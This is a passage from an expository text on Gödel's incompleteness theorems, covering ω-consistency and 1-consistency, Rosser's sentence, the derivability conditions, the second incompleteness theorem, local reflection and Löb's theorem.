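2. It follows by logic that T proves ∃y Prf_T(y,⌜G⌝), which is Pr_T(⌜G⌝).
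3. From G and the equivalence, T also proves ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝).
4. Lines 2 and 3 show that T is inconsistent.

*Second half: if T is ω-consistent, T does not prove ¬G.* Suppose T is ω-consistent and proves ¬G.

1. By the equivalence, T proves Pr_T(⌜G⌝), which is ∃y Prf_T(y,⌜G⌝).
2. T is consistent, since it is ω-consistent, so by the first half it does not prove G.
3. No number codes a proof of G, so T proves ¬Prf_T(n,⌜G⌝) for every numeral n.
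4. Lines 1 and 3 show that T is ω-inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption.

The first half of the sketch used soundness to infer that [R(q); q] is true, but the published proof does not make this inference. If T proves G, the proof has a specific code that T can check by computation, so the contradiction is between two theorems of T.

The second half of the sketch used the truth of the negation to conclude that a proof of [R(q); q] exists. The published proof uses only the fact that T proves ∃y Prf_T(y,⌜G⌝). If T were sound, this theorem would be true and some number would code a proof of G. ω-consistency leads to the same conclusion without the notion of truth. If T is ω-consistent and proves ∃y Prf_T(y,⌜G⌝), there is a number n for which T does not prove ¬Prf_T(n,⌜G⌝). But T does prove ¬Prf_T(n,⌜G⌝) for every number n that does not code a proof of G, so this n must code one. T would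 then prove G, contrary to the first half.

This is the only place where the proof needs more than consistency, and it applies ω-consistency to just one formula, Prf_T(y,⌜G⌝). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that 1-consistency, the special case of ω-consistency for Σ₁ sentences, is therefore enough.

Gödel also considers what follows if P is assumed only to be consistent. Then P does not prove G, the sentence ∀xN(x,p), which means that every number has the property N(x,p). P does prove N(n,p) for each number n, so it cannot also prove ¬N(n,p) for any n, and therefore cannot produce a counterexample to G. But consistency alone does not rule out that P proves a counterexample exists.

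The proof is constructive. Gödel claims that, given a proof in P of either G or ¬G, one could write down a proof of ¬G and, for any number n, a proof of N(n,p), which together make P ω-inconsistent. If the given proof is of G, one can derive a contradiction by the first half of the argument, and every formula follows. If it is of ¬G, one checks whether n codes a proof of G. If n does not, the method behind Theorem V supplies a proof of N(n,p). If it does, P proves both G and ¬G, and again every formula follows.

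### What the theorem claims

Theorem VI of the paper covers P and every system formed by adding a recursive class of axioms to it. If such a system is ω-consistent, there is a sentence of the form ∀xF(x), with F recursive, that it neither proves nor disproves. Gödel gives the example of adding the axiom of choice and the generalized continuum hypothesis, two principles about infinite sets, which would still leave some sentences undecided if the resulting system is ω-consistent.

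Gödel then lists everything the proof requires of a system: its axioms and rules must be recursive, Theorem V must hold for it, and it must be ω-consistent. He says the first two requirements are easy to confirm for the usual axiom systems of set theory and for a system of number theory with Peano's axioms and definitions by recursion. The theorem is conditional on ω-consistency, which he does not prove for any of these systems.

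The theorem states that two strings are unprovable, not that G is true, and its proof uses no interpretation of P. Both Zach and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat the truth of G as a further observation. G is true if T is consistent, because T then does not prove G, and so no number codes a proof of G. Under the standard interpretation, this is what ∀y¬Prf_T(y,⌜G⌝) means, so that sentence is true. In Gödel's construction, G itself has this meaning. If G comes from the diagonal lemma, Q proves that G is equivalent to that sentence, and since Q is sound, G is also true.

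This argument assumes only that T is consistent, but someone who has no reason to believe that T is consistent has no reason from this argument to believe G.

### P with the negation of its Gödel sentence

When Gödel defined ω-consistency, he said he would show that it is stronger than consistency. His example is P + ¬G, the system P with ¬G added as an axiom.

The system P + ¬G is consistent if P is. If it proved a contradiction, P would prove that ¬G leads to a contradiction and would therefore prove G, which the first half of the theorem rules out. But P + ¬G is not ω-consistent. Since P does not prove G, P proves N(n,p) for every numeral n, so P + ¬G does too. P + ¬G also proves ¬∀xN(x,p), since this is its axiom ¬G.

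In a footnote, Gödel concedes that the example depends on the consistency of P. If P were inconsistent, every extension of it would be too. The example with Q needs no such assumption about a strong system, because we can describe the structure with a and b completely and check Q's axioms in it one by one.

If ¬G is added to P, the resulting theory proves the false statement that some number codes a proof of G in P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that any structure in which such a theory holds must contain objects besides the natural numbers, and that one of them must satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of G". That object does not code a proof in the ordinary sense of a finite list of formulas. The additional objects could not be as simple as a and b, because P has induction and so proves both 0 + x = x and x ≠ Sx for all x.

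P + ¬G also shows that the second half of the theorem can fail for a consistent system. Write T′ for P + ¬G and G′ for its Gödel sentence. T′ proves that P proves G. Since T′ extends P and has ¬G as an axiom, it can also prove that T′ is inconsistent and that T′ therefore proves every sentence, including G′. So T′ proves Pr_T′(⌜G′⌝), and by the equivalence for G′ it proves ¬G′, even though T′ is consistent.

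Theorem VI does not apply to a system like this. Zach observes that the question of whether such systems have undecidable sentences stayed open until 1936, when J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.

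## From ω-consistency to consistency alone, 1931–1936

Gödel's proof applies ω-consistency to a single formula, so 1-consistency is enough to show that his sentence is undecidable. Consistency alone is not enough, and Rosser's 1936 proof uses a different sentence.

### 1-consistency

A theory T is 1-consistent if there is no Δ₀ formula A(x) for which T proves ∃xA(x) and also proves ¬A(n) for every numeral n. (x may stand for several variables, with a numeral for each.) This definition mentions only what T proves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a version in terms of truth, which is that T proves no false Σ₁ sentence. The two versions are equivalent for theories that contain Q.

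- Suppose T proves a false Σ₁ sentence ∃xA(x), where A is Δ₀. Then ¬A(n) is true for every n. Q proves every true Δ₀ sentence, so T proves every ¬A(n) and is not 1-consistent.
- Suppose T is not 1-consistent, so that it proves some ∃xA(x) and every ¬A(n). If ∃xA(x) is false, T has proved a false Σ₁ sentence. If it is true, then A(n) is true for some n and Q proves it, so T is inconsistent and proves every false Σ₁ sentence there is.

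1-consistency is thus a fragment of soundness definable without the notion of truth. This does not conflict with the undefinability theorem, because the fragment concerns only Σ₁ sentences, and a Σ₁ sentence is true if and only if Q proves it.

1-consistency is enough for the second half of Gödel's proof, which shows that T does not prove ¬G. If T proved ¬G, it would also prove Pr_T(⌜G⌝), which is a Σ₁ sentence. By the first half, T does not prove G, so this sentence is false, and a 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ₁ sentence.

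This version of the theorem covers more theories than Gödel's, since Salehi shows that a theory can be free of false Σ₁ theorems and still be ω-inconsistent. It does not cover Q with the axiom ∃x(0 + x ≠ x), because that axiom is a false Σ₁ sentence.

### The exact condition for Gödel's sentence

On the last page of the 1931 paper, Gödel remarks that one can replace ω-consistency with the assumption that the system does not prove its own inconsistency. For a theory T, this means that T does not prove ¬Con_T or, equivalently, that T + Con_T is consistent.

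Gödel claimed only that the condition is sufficient. Isaacson proved in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Undecidability of the Gödel Sentence* that it is also necessary, so *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) calls it optimal. Both directions have short proofs if T contains PA.

*If T + Con_T is consistent, G is undecidable in T.*

1. T is consistent, since it is part of T + Con_T, so T does not prove G.
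2. The argument that a consistent T does not prove G is elementary, and T can carry it out for itself. Therefore T ⊢ Con_T → ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝).
3. Suppose T proves ¬G. Then it proves Pr_T(⌜G⌝), and by line 2 it proves ¬Con_T.
4. This makes T + Con_T inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

*If G is undecidable in T, T + Con_T is consistent.*

1. Suppose T + Con_T is inconsistent. Then T proves ¬Con_T, which is equivalent to Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝).
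2. T proves 0 = 1 → G, because Q refutes 0 = 1. So anyone with a proof of 0 = 1 could extend it to a proof of G, and T can verify this: T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝) → Pr_T(⌜G⌝).
3. T therefore proves Pr_T(⌜G⌝), and hence ¬G, so G is not undecidable.

The two proofs together show that T proves G ↔ Con_T. The condition that T does not prove ¬Con_T is therefore exact, and in a sense it only restates that T does not refute G. But it can be stated without G, and it is as concrete as consistency, since one finite proof of ¬Con_T shows that a theory fails it.

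Every 1-consistent theory meets the condition. Such a theory is consistent, so ¬Con_T is a false Σ₁ sentence and T does not prove it. The converse fails. Let S be PA + Con_PA and let H be the Gödel sentence of S. Let T be PA with the additional axiom Pr_S(⌜H⌝). S is sound and does not prove H, so the new axiom is a false Σ₁ sentence and T is not 1-consistent. T + Con_T is consistent all the same:

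1. S + ¬H is consistent, because S does not prove H.
2. S + ¬H proves Pr_S(⌜H⌝), so it contains T.
3. For each Σ₁ sentence, PA proves that if the sentence holds, then PA proves it. So S + ¬H proves that Pr_S(⌜H⌝) is already a theorem of PA and that T has no theorems beyond those of PA.
4. Con_PA is an axiom of S, so by line 3 S + ¬H proves Con_T.
5. S + ¬H therefore contains T + Con_T, which must be consistent too.

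The Gödel sentence of this T is undecidable in T, but T + Con_T decides its own Gödel sentence. T + Con_T has the same theorems as S + ¬H, which refutes its own Gödel sentence, just as P + ¬G does.

If T is 1-consistent, then so is T + Con_T. Suppose T is 1-consistent and T + Con_T proves a Σ₁ sentence B. Then T proves ¬Con_T ∨ B, which is equivalent to a Σ₁ sentence and is therefore true by the 1-consistency of T. Since ¬Con_T is false, B is true. For this reason, *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) assumes 1-consistency when it considers repeatedly adding consistency statements to a theory.

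### A consistent theory that refutes its own Gödel sentence

Gödel added in parentheses that some consistent systems do prove the statement of their own inconsistency. A standard example is PA + ¬Con_PA, or U for short. Since PA proves that Con_PA is equivalent to PA's own Gödel sentence, U is Gödel's example P + ¬G with PA in place of P, and it refutes its own Gödel sentence in the same way:

1. U is consistent. If it proved a contradiction, PA would prove Con_PA, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.
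2. By its axiom ¬Con_PA, U proves Pr_PA(⌜0 = 1⌝). Every proof in PA is also a proof in U, and PA can prove this, so U proves Pr_U(⌜0 = 1⌝) and therefore ¬Con_U.
3. Let G_U be the Gödel sentence of U. A proof of 0 = 1 extends to a proof of G_U, so U proves Pr_U(⌜G_U⌝), and hence ¬G_U.

Con_U and G_U are both true, and U refutes both.

No refinement of Gödel's argument can prove G undecidable from consistency alone, because U is consistent and decides its Gödel sentence. A theory T also cannot, in general, prove that its consistency implies the consistency of T + Con_T. If it did, T + Con_T would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent by the second theorem.

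### Rosser's sentence

Rosser (1936), in *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church*, first modified Gödel's proofs to cover a much more general class of systems. Then, "by sacrificing some generality", he proved that a system has undecidable sentences if it is consistent. He also strengthened a result of Alonzo Church by showing that no computation can decide which formulas of such a consistent system are provable. Stephen Kleene read an early draft and supplied a lemma, with its proof, that generalized three of Rosser's own.

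In present notation, Rosser's sentence for a theory T that contains Q is a sentence R for which T proves

R ↔ ∀y(Prf_T(y,⌜R⌝) → ∃z ≤ y Prf_T(z,⌜¬R⌝)).

Roughly, R means "for every proof of R there is a proof of R's negation that is at least as short". The formula compares the codes of the proofs rather than their lengths. In Heck's hexadecimal code, where each symbol is one digit, a proof with a smaller code never has more symbols, so "at least as short" is accurate. The diagonal lemma gives us R once we have a formula that relates the code of a sentence to the code of its negation. Q can represent this relation because a program can compute one code from the other.

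Two facts about Q make the proof work. For each numeral k, Q proves

- that whatever is at most k is one of 0, 1, …, k;
- that every x satisfies x ≤ k or k ≤ x.

The second fact compares x with a fixed numeral. The proof does not require that any two objects be comparable.

*If T is consistent, T does not prove R.* Suppose T proves R.

1. Some number n codes the proof, so T proves Prf_T(n,⌜R⌝).
2. From R and the equivalence, T proves ∃z ≤ n Prf_T(z,⌜¬R⌝).
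3. T is consistent, so there is no proof of ¬R. T therefore proves ¬Prf_T(0,⌜¬R⌝), ¬Prf_T(1,⌜¬R⌝) and so on up to ¬Prf_T(n,⌜¬R⌝).
4. By the first fact, these n + 1 theorems cover everything that is at most n, so T proves ¬∃z ≤ n Prf_T(z,⌜¬R⌝).
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict the consistency of T.

*If T is consistent, T does not prove ¬R.* Suppose T proves ¬R.

1. Some number m codes the proof, so T proves Prf_T(m,⌜¬R⌝).
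2. T is consistent, so there is no proof of R. T therefore proves ¬Prf_T(0,⌜R⌝), ¬Prf_T(1,⌜R⌝) and so on up to ¬Prf_T(m,⌜R⌝).
3. By the first fact, T proves that no y ≤ m satisfies Prf_T(y,⌜R⌝). By the second, it proves that any y that does satisfy this formula has m ≤ y.
4. For any such y, line 1 supplies a z ≤ y with Prf_T(z,⌜¬R⌝), namely m. So T proves ∀y(Prf_T(y,⌜R⌝) → ∃z ≤ y Prf_T(z,⌜¬R⌝)).
5. By the equivalence, T proves R as well as ¬R, which contradicts its consistency.

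Gödel needed ω-consistency because no finite proof can combine the theorems ¬Prf_T(n,⌜G⌝), one for each number n, into the statement that G has no proof. In Rosser's argument, the supposed proof of ¬R has a code m, and only the numbers up to m need checking. *A Simple Character String Proof of the "True but Unprovable" Version* (2014) states that the conjunction of these finitely many statements is itself a sentence, so the system can use it in a proof. Any proof of R with a code larger than m comes after the proof of ¬R, which is all that R requires.

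The theory U = PA + ¬Con_PA shows the difference. U proves that every sentence has a proof in U, so it proves Pr_U(⌜G_U⌝) and therefore refutes G_U. Let R_U be Rosser's sentence for U. U also proves both Pr_U(⌜R_U⌝) and Pr_U(⌜¬R_U⌝), but R_U depends on which of the two proofs comes first, and those results don't settle that. Since U is consistent, Rosser's theorem implies that U proves neither R_U nor its negation.

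### What Rosser's proof costs

Rosser's theorem shows the undecidability not of G but of a more complicated sentence, R, whose meaning depends on the order of the proofs as well as on which proofs exist. A sentence is "Rosser-provable" if it has a proof shorter than any proof of its negation, and R is equivalent in T to the statement that R is not Rosser-provable. In a consistent theory, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones, because no provable sentence has a provable negation. But T may be unable to prove that the two notions agree. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* classes Rosser's formula as non-standard, because it lacks some of the properties of Pr_T on which the usual proof of the second theorem relies. Logicians later used this in certain consistency proofs.

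The order of proofs depends on how they are coded, and this choice can change the results. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) mentions that some standard choices of Prf_T give undecidable sentences that T proves equivalent to their own Rosser-provability, while others give none. The proof of Rosser's theorem works for any of these choices.

Replacing G with R still gives a true sentence if T is consistent. In that case T has no proof of R, so the right-hand side of the equivalence is true because it has no counterexample. When R comes from the diagonal lemma, R is then true as well, for the same reason as G. The same is true of any Π₁ sentence that T proves equivalent to the statement that it is not Rosser-provable. If such a sentence were false, its negation would be a true Σ₁ sentence, so Q would prove it, contradicting Rosser's theorem.

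A more complex sentence can be false even if T is consistent and proves the sentence equivalent to its own Rosser-unprovability. Suppose T is consistent but proves some false sentence F. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "x is not Rosser-provable, and F". The resulting sentence is false because F is false, but since T proves F, T also proves that the sentence is equivalent to its own Rosser-unprovability. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* proves that all sentences with this equivalence in T are true if and only if T is sound.

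### A machine-checked comparison

Rosser wrote that he was sacrificing some generality. Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, worked out what the two versions of the theorem require. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Instead of fixing a language and axioms, they left the logic largely unspecified and added an assumption only when a proof needed it. They also distinguished a basic theory, such as Q, from the possibly much stronger theory T whose incompleteness is at issue. Their assumptions for the two theorems compare as follows:

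| Assumption | Gödel's version | Rosser's version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on T | ω-consistency | consistency |
| The basic theory can check proofs in T | yes | yes |
| The basic theory can compute self-substitution | yes | yes |
| The basic theory can compute negation | no | yes |
| The numerals have a suitable ordering | no | yes |

The last row stands for two conditions, which do the work of the two facts about Q:

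- If the basic theory proves A(m) for every numeral m, then T proves that A holds for everything below any given numeral n.
- For every numeral n there is a finite set of numerals such that T proves that everything is either in the set or above n.

The proof that R is unprovable uses the first condition, and the proof that ¬R is unprovable uses the second. If T also proves that nothing below a numeral n is above it, the second condition implies the first.

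Popescu and Traytel consider the negation requirement minor but think the ordering creates "a significant generality gap in favor of Gödel's version". Rosser's trick also makes it harder to show that the sentence itself is unprovable. For G, the proof uses only consistency and the principle that whenever T proves a sentence, the basic theory proves that T proves it. For R, the argument must examine individual proofs and compare their codes. Popescu and Traytel therefore reject the usual view that Rosser's theorem is a strict improvement on Gödel's, except for theories of arithmetic in first-order logic.

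That exception includes every theory considered here. Q and all its extensions meet both ordering conditions, so for these theories Rosser's assumption is weaker. The objection matters to someone trying to prove incompleteness for an unfamiliar logic, where a usable ordering of the numerals may be hard to find.

The analysis also revealed two requirements that textbooks tend to leave implicit. First, under most codings some numbers do not code any proof, and the basic theory must prove that each of these numbers, too, is not a proof of the sentence in question. Otherwise, one could not infer from "there is no proof of G" that ¬Prf_T(n,⌜G⌝) is a theorem for every numeral n. Second, both theorems hold in intuitionistic logic, which does not allow one to infer A from ¬¬A, but ω-consistency has to be stronger there: if T proves ¬A(n) for every numeral n, it must not prove even ¬¬∃xA(x).

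## Why a system cannot prove itself sound, 1931–1955

The first half of Gödel's proof establishes that if T is consistent, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G. Arithmetic can express this as

Con_T → ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝).

Let T be any formal system that contains PA, and let Con_T be the sentence of T that expresses T's consistency. T can prove the formalized first incompleteness theorem, which is that if T is consistent, T does not prove its Gödel sentence G_T. T also proves that G_T is equivalent to the statement that G_T is unprovable in T. So if T proved Con_T, it would also prove G_T, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent T. This gives the second incompleteness theorem, that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con_T.

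The sketch at the beginning of the 1931 paper relies on the soundness of T, which T can neither state nor reason from, so the sketch could not have led to this result.

John von Neumann found the second theorem on his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote to Gödel about this "remarkable" corollary on 20 November 1930. Gödel's paper, which already contained it, had reached the journal three days earlier.

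### The proof inside the system

Gödel only sketched the proof. He observed that the first half of his argument assumes nothing but consistency and claimed that one could formalize it in the system itself. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, recounts that Gödel promised a detailed proof in a later paper but never published one. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. It relied on a list of technical properties of the formula for provability. In 1955 Martin Löb added a property that led to the list most logicians use today, the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. For all sentences A and B:

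- **D1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜A⌝).
- **D2.** T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜A → B⌝) → (Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → Pr_T(⌜B⌝)).
- **D3.** T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → Pr_T(⌜Pr_T(⌜A⌝)⌝).

D1 holds because a proof of A has a definite code, and Q can check it. For D2, a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as a last line. T has to prove that this works whatever the codes of the two proofs are, and it does so by induction.

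D3 is D1 formalized as a theorem of T. The sentence Pr_T(⌜A⌝) is Σ₁, and Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence. The proof of this fact goes step by step through the terms and quantifiers of a sentence. PA has enough induction to formalize that proof, but Q does not, so the usual proof of the second theorem needs a stronger theory than the first theorem does. A version of the second theorem holds for Q, but logicians disagree about whether the sentence it concerns expresses consistency in such a weak theory.

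These explanations leave out a great deal of work. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), which describes a computer-checked proof of both theorems, calls the explicit formalization difficult even with current software. For example, every detail of the proof of D2, which looks obvious, required low-level inferences in the formal calculus.

With the three conditions, the rest is short. Let G be a Gödel sentence for T, so that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝).

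1. By the equivalence, T ⊢ G → (Pr_T(⌜G⌝) → 0 = 1).
2. By D1, T proves that the sentence in line 1 is provable.
3. By D2, used twice, T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜G⌝) → (Pr_T(⌜Pr_T(⌜G⌝)⌝) → Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝)).
4. By D3, T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜G⌝) → Pr_T(⌜Pr_T(⌜G⌝)⌝).
5. From lines 3 and 4, T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜G⌝) → Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝).
6. This is logically equivalent to T ⊢ Con_T → ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝).

Line 6 is the first half of Gödel's theorem, now proved in T. If T also proved Con_T, it would prove ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝) and therefore G. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con_T either.

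### Which sentence expresses consistency

The first theorem only requires a formula that picks out the right sentences as provable. For the second, it also matters how the formula does this. Rosser-provability, which requires a proof with a smaller code than any proof of the negation, shows why. If T is consistent, this notion picks out exactly the provable sentences, yet T proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable:

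1. T proves 0 ≠ 1. Let m be the code of a proof.
2. If T is consistent, none of the numbers 0, 1, …, m codes a proof of 0 = 1, and T can verify this by calculation.
3. T also proves that any proof of 0 = 1 with a code larger than m comes too late, because m already codes a proof of the negation.
4. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including this one.

This does not contradict the second theorem, because Rosser-provability does not meet all three conditions. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) includes an exercise on why, informally, D2 should fail. One answer is that A → B and A may both have proofs with small codes, while the proof of B built from them has a larger code. T cannot rule out a proof of ¬B with a smaller code than that, although it could if it could prove its own consistency.

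Solomon Feferman called the second theorem intensional because the consistency formula must in some sense mean that the system is consistent, as well as being true when the system is consistent. In 1960 he replaced the case-by-case check of D1 to D3 with a test that requires only looking at the formula. He fixed a standard formula for provability in pure logic and required a Σ₁ formula to represent the axioms of T. If T is a consistent extension of PA, it does not prove any consistency statement built this way.

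Even the standard conditions do not cover every natural way of stating consistency. Kurahashi compares three:

- no formula is provable together with its negation, the statement Hilbert and Bernays used;
- 0 ≠ 0 is not provable, which is Con_T with a different false sentence;
- some formula is not provable, which is Gödel's own statement.

For formulas that meet D1, the first statement implies the second, and the second implies the third, but the converses can fail. D1, D2 and D3 are enough to show that a consistent T does not prove the second statement. Kurahashi proves that neither these conditions nor those of Hilbert and Bernays are enough to show the same for Gödel's version.

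By D1 and D2, T proves for each formula A that if 0 ≠ 0 is provable, so is A. But to derive the second statement from the third, T has to prove this for all formulas at once, and proving each instance is again not enough. The formulas Pr_T that logicians usually construct also meet stronger conditions, which state D2 as a single generalization about all formulas. The three statements are then equivalent in T, and Gödel's theorem holds as he stated it.

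### Consistency, 1-consistency and ω-consistency

T can also state the stronger conditions from the history of the first theorem, but each takes a more complex sentence:

| Condition on T | What the sentence states | Class |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 | Π₁ |
| 1-consistency | for every Δ₀ formula A(x), if T proves ∃xA(x), then A(n) is true for some n | Π₂ |
| ω-consistency | for every formula A(x), if T proves ∃xA(x), then for some n, T does not prove ¬A(n) | Π₃ |
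| soundness | no such sentence | – |

The word "true" causes no problem in the second row because a computer can check whether a Δ₀ sentence is true, and arithmetic can describe the check. In the last row, the word would have to apply to every sentence, which the undefinability of truth rules out.

The two stronger conditions, 1-consistency and ω-consistency, both imply consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. T can prove these implications, so if it proved that it met either condition, it would also prove Con_T. A consistent T therefore proves none of the three.

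An ω-consistent T stays ω-consistent when we add the denial of its own ω-consistency as an axiom, a sharper result that Salehi credits to a 1937 paper by Rosser. Similarly, a consistent T stays consistent when we add ¬Con_T, the denial of its own consistency.

Because the first theorem rests on a weaker assumption than soundness, anyone studying T from outside has less to establish before concluding that T is incomplete. T still cannot prove this weaker assumption about itself. The second theorem is as strong as it is because the first half of Gödel's argument assumes only that T is consistent. If that half had needed ω-consistency, formalizing it would have shown only that T does not prove its own ω-consistency, leaving open whether T could prove Con_T.

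### Soundness one sentence at a time

T cannot state that everything it proves is true, but it can state for any single sentence A that if T proves A, then A:

Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A.

The local reflection scheme for T contains, for each sentence A, the instance "if T proves A, then A". An instance doesn't need the word "true", because it contains A itself instead of the statement that A is true. It is false exactly when T proves A and A is false, so all the instances are true if and only if T is sound. If A is restricted to Σ₁ sentences, they are all true if and only if T is 1-consistent.

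If T is consistent, it cannot prove every instance of the scheme Pr_T(⌜φ⌝) → φ. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the instance for 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝), which is Con_T, and T cannot prove Con_T. T also cannot prove the instance for the Gödel sentence G. In T, Pr_T(⌜G⌝) → G is equivalent to Pr_T(⌜G⌝) → ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝), hence to ¬Pr_T(⌜G⌝), and hence to G, which T does not prove.

T easily proves the instance Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A when it already proves A, because by logic alone a theorem follows from any sentence. Such an instance is useless as an assurance, because anyone with a proof of A in T doesn't need it to obtain A.

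It may seem surprising that T has any trouble with the others. For every number n, T proves

Prf_T(n,⌜A⌝) → A.

For each number n, T proves the implication Prf_T(n,⌜A⌝) → A. If n codes a proof of A, then T proves A, and the implication follows. If n does not code a proof of A, then T proves ¬Prf_T(n,⌜A⌝), and the implication follows again. But T may be unable to prove the generalization ∀y(Prf_T(y,⌜A⌝) → A), which is equivalent to the reflection instance Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A.

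### Henkin's question

Löb found out exactly which instances T proves while answering a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952. G is equivalent in T to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence that instead expresses its own provability is provable or independent of the system.

Let H be a sentence with T ⊢ H ↔ Pr_T(⌜H⌝). If T proves H, then H is true, and if T does not prove H, then H is false. Neither case leads to a contradiction, so the arguments about G do not settle whether T proves H.

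Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula one uses for provability. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, explain his point with simpler examples that Henkin suggested. In a language with enough function symbols, there is a term t whose value is the code of the sentence

t ≠ t ∧ Pr_T(t).

We can now use "x ≠ t ∧ Pr_T(x)" as the formula for "x is provable". If T is consistent, this formula applies to the same sentences as Pr_T(x), because it excludes only the sentence with code t, which T refutes and therefore does not prove. Substituting t for x gives the sentence with code t. Under the new formula, this sentence expresses its own provability, and T refutes it. A similar construction with "x = t ∨ Pr_T(x)" gives a sentence that T proves.

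In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to t" is a different notion from "provable", even if both apply to the same sentences, and that the question remained open for the ordinary formula. Halbach and Visser note that neither of Kreisel's formulas would now count as a proper way to express provability.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, settled the ordinary case by proving that any such sentence H is provable. His first version of the argument dealt only with Henkin's sentence. The journal's referee, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy was Henkin, suggested the general theorem.

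### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is that, for every sentence A,

if T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A, then T ⊢ A.

The proof uses a sentence that one can paraphrase as "If I am provable, then A". The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula Pr_T(x) → A, gives a sentence L such that

T ⊢ L ↔ (Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → A).

Suppose that T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A.

1. T ⊢ L → (Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → A), by the equivalence.
2. T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜L → (Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → A)⌝), by D1.
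3. T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → Pr_T(⌜Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → A⌝), by D2.
4. T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → (Pr_T(⌜Pr_T(⌜L⌝)⌝) → Pr_T(⌜A⌝)), by D2 again.
5. T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → Pr_T(⌜Pr_T(⌜L⌝)⌝), by D3.
6. T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → Pr_T(⌜A⌝), from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜L⌝) → A, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. T ⊢ L, because line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
9. T ⊢ Pr_T(⌜L⌝), by D1.
10. T ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof does not use the supposition until line 7. The lines before it hold for every sentence A, and they show that a proof of L would yield a proof of A.

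Löb pointed out that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then if B is true, A is true, so A is true. We have shown that if B is true, then A is true. This conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument would make every sentence true. Unlike the liar paradox, it does not use the word "not", so Löb recommended it as a test for formal systems that have no sign for negation.

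In the paradox, "A is true" and A are interchangeable. The formal proof replaces "true" with Pr_T, and the step from Pr_T(⌜A⌝) to A at line 7 needs a justification. Löb's theorem shows that T proves the required implication, Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A, only when T already proves A.

If T proves A, then it also proves Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A. Löb's theorem gives the converse, so T proves Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A if and only if it proves A. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who accepts PA will readily agree, even without a proof of the conjecture, that if PA proves it, then it is true. But PA proves the formal version of this conditional only if it proves the conjecture.

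Henkin's question is a special case. T proves H ↔ Pr_T(⌜H⌝) and therefore Pr_T(⌜H⌝) → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem is another special case, in which A is 0 = 1. If T proved Con_T, it would prove Pr_T(⌜0 = 1⌝) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

One can also derive Löb's theorem from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves Pr_T(⌜A⌝) → A but not A.

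1. T + ¬A is consistent, since T does not prove A.
2. T + ¬A proves ¬Pr_T(⌜A⌝), from its axiom ¬A and the supposition.
3. If T + ¬A proved a contradiction, T would prove A. T + ¬A can verify this.
4. So from line 2, T + ¬A proves its own consistency.
5. By the second theorem, T + ¬A is inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

Suppose someone doubted whether a system was consistent and then found a proof of its consistency in that system. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* observes that the proof would give no reason for confidence, even if the second theorem were false. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so the doubter would have expected such a proof whether or not the system was consistent.

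By the second theorem, if T contains PA and Con_T is built from a formula that meets D1 to D3, a proof of Con_T in T would show that T is inconsistent. The steps above turn such a proof into an explicit contradiction. T would prove G by line 6, then Pr_T(⌜G⌝) by D1, and then ¬G.

A system's proof of its own inconsistency is not reliable either. For example, the theory U = PA + ¬Con_PA is consistent but proves ¬Con_U. A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2016) discusses adding Con_U to U, which makes the theory inconsistent even though Con_U is true.

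If T proves ¬Con_T, then T is unsound, whether or not it is consistent. If T is consistent, ¬Con_T is false, so T has proved a false sentence. If T is inconsistent, ¬Con_T is true, but T also proves false sentences, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

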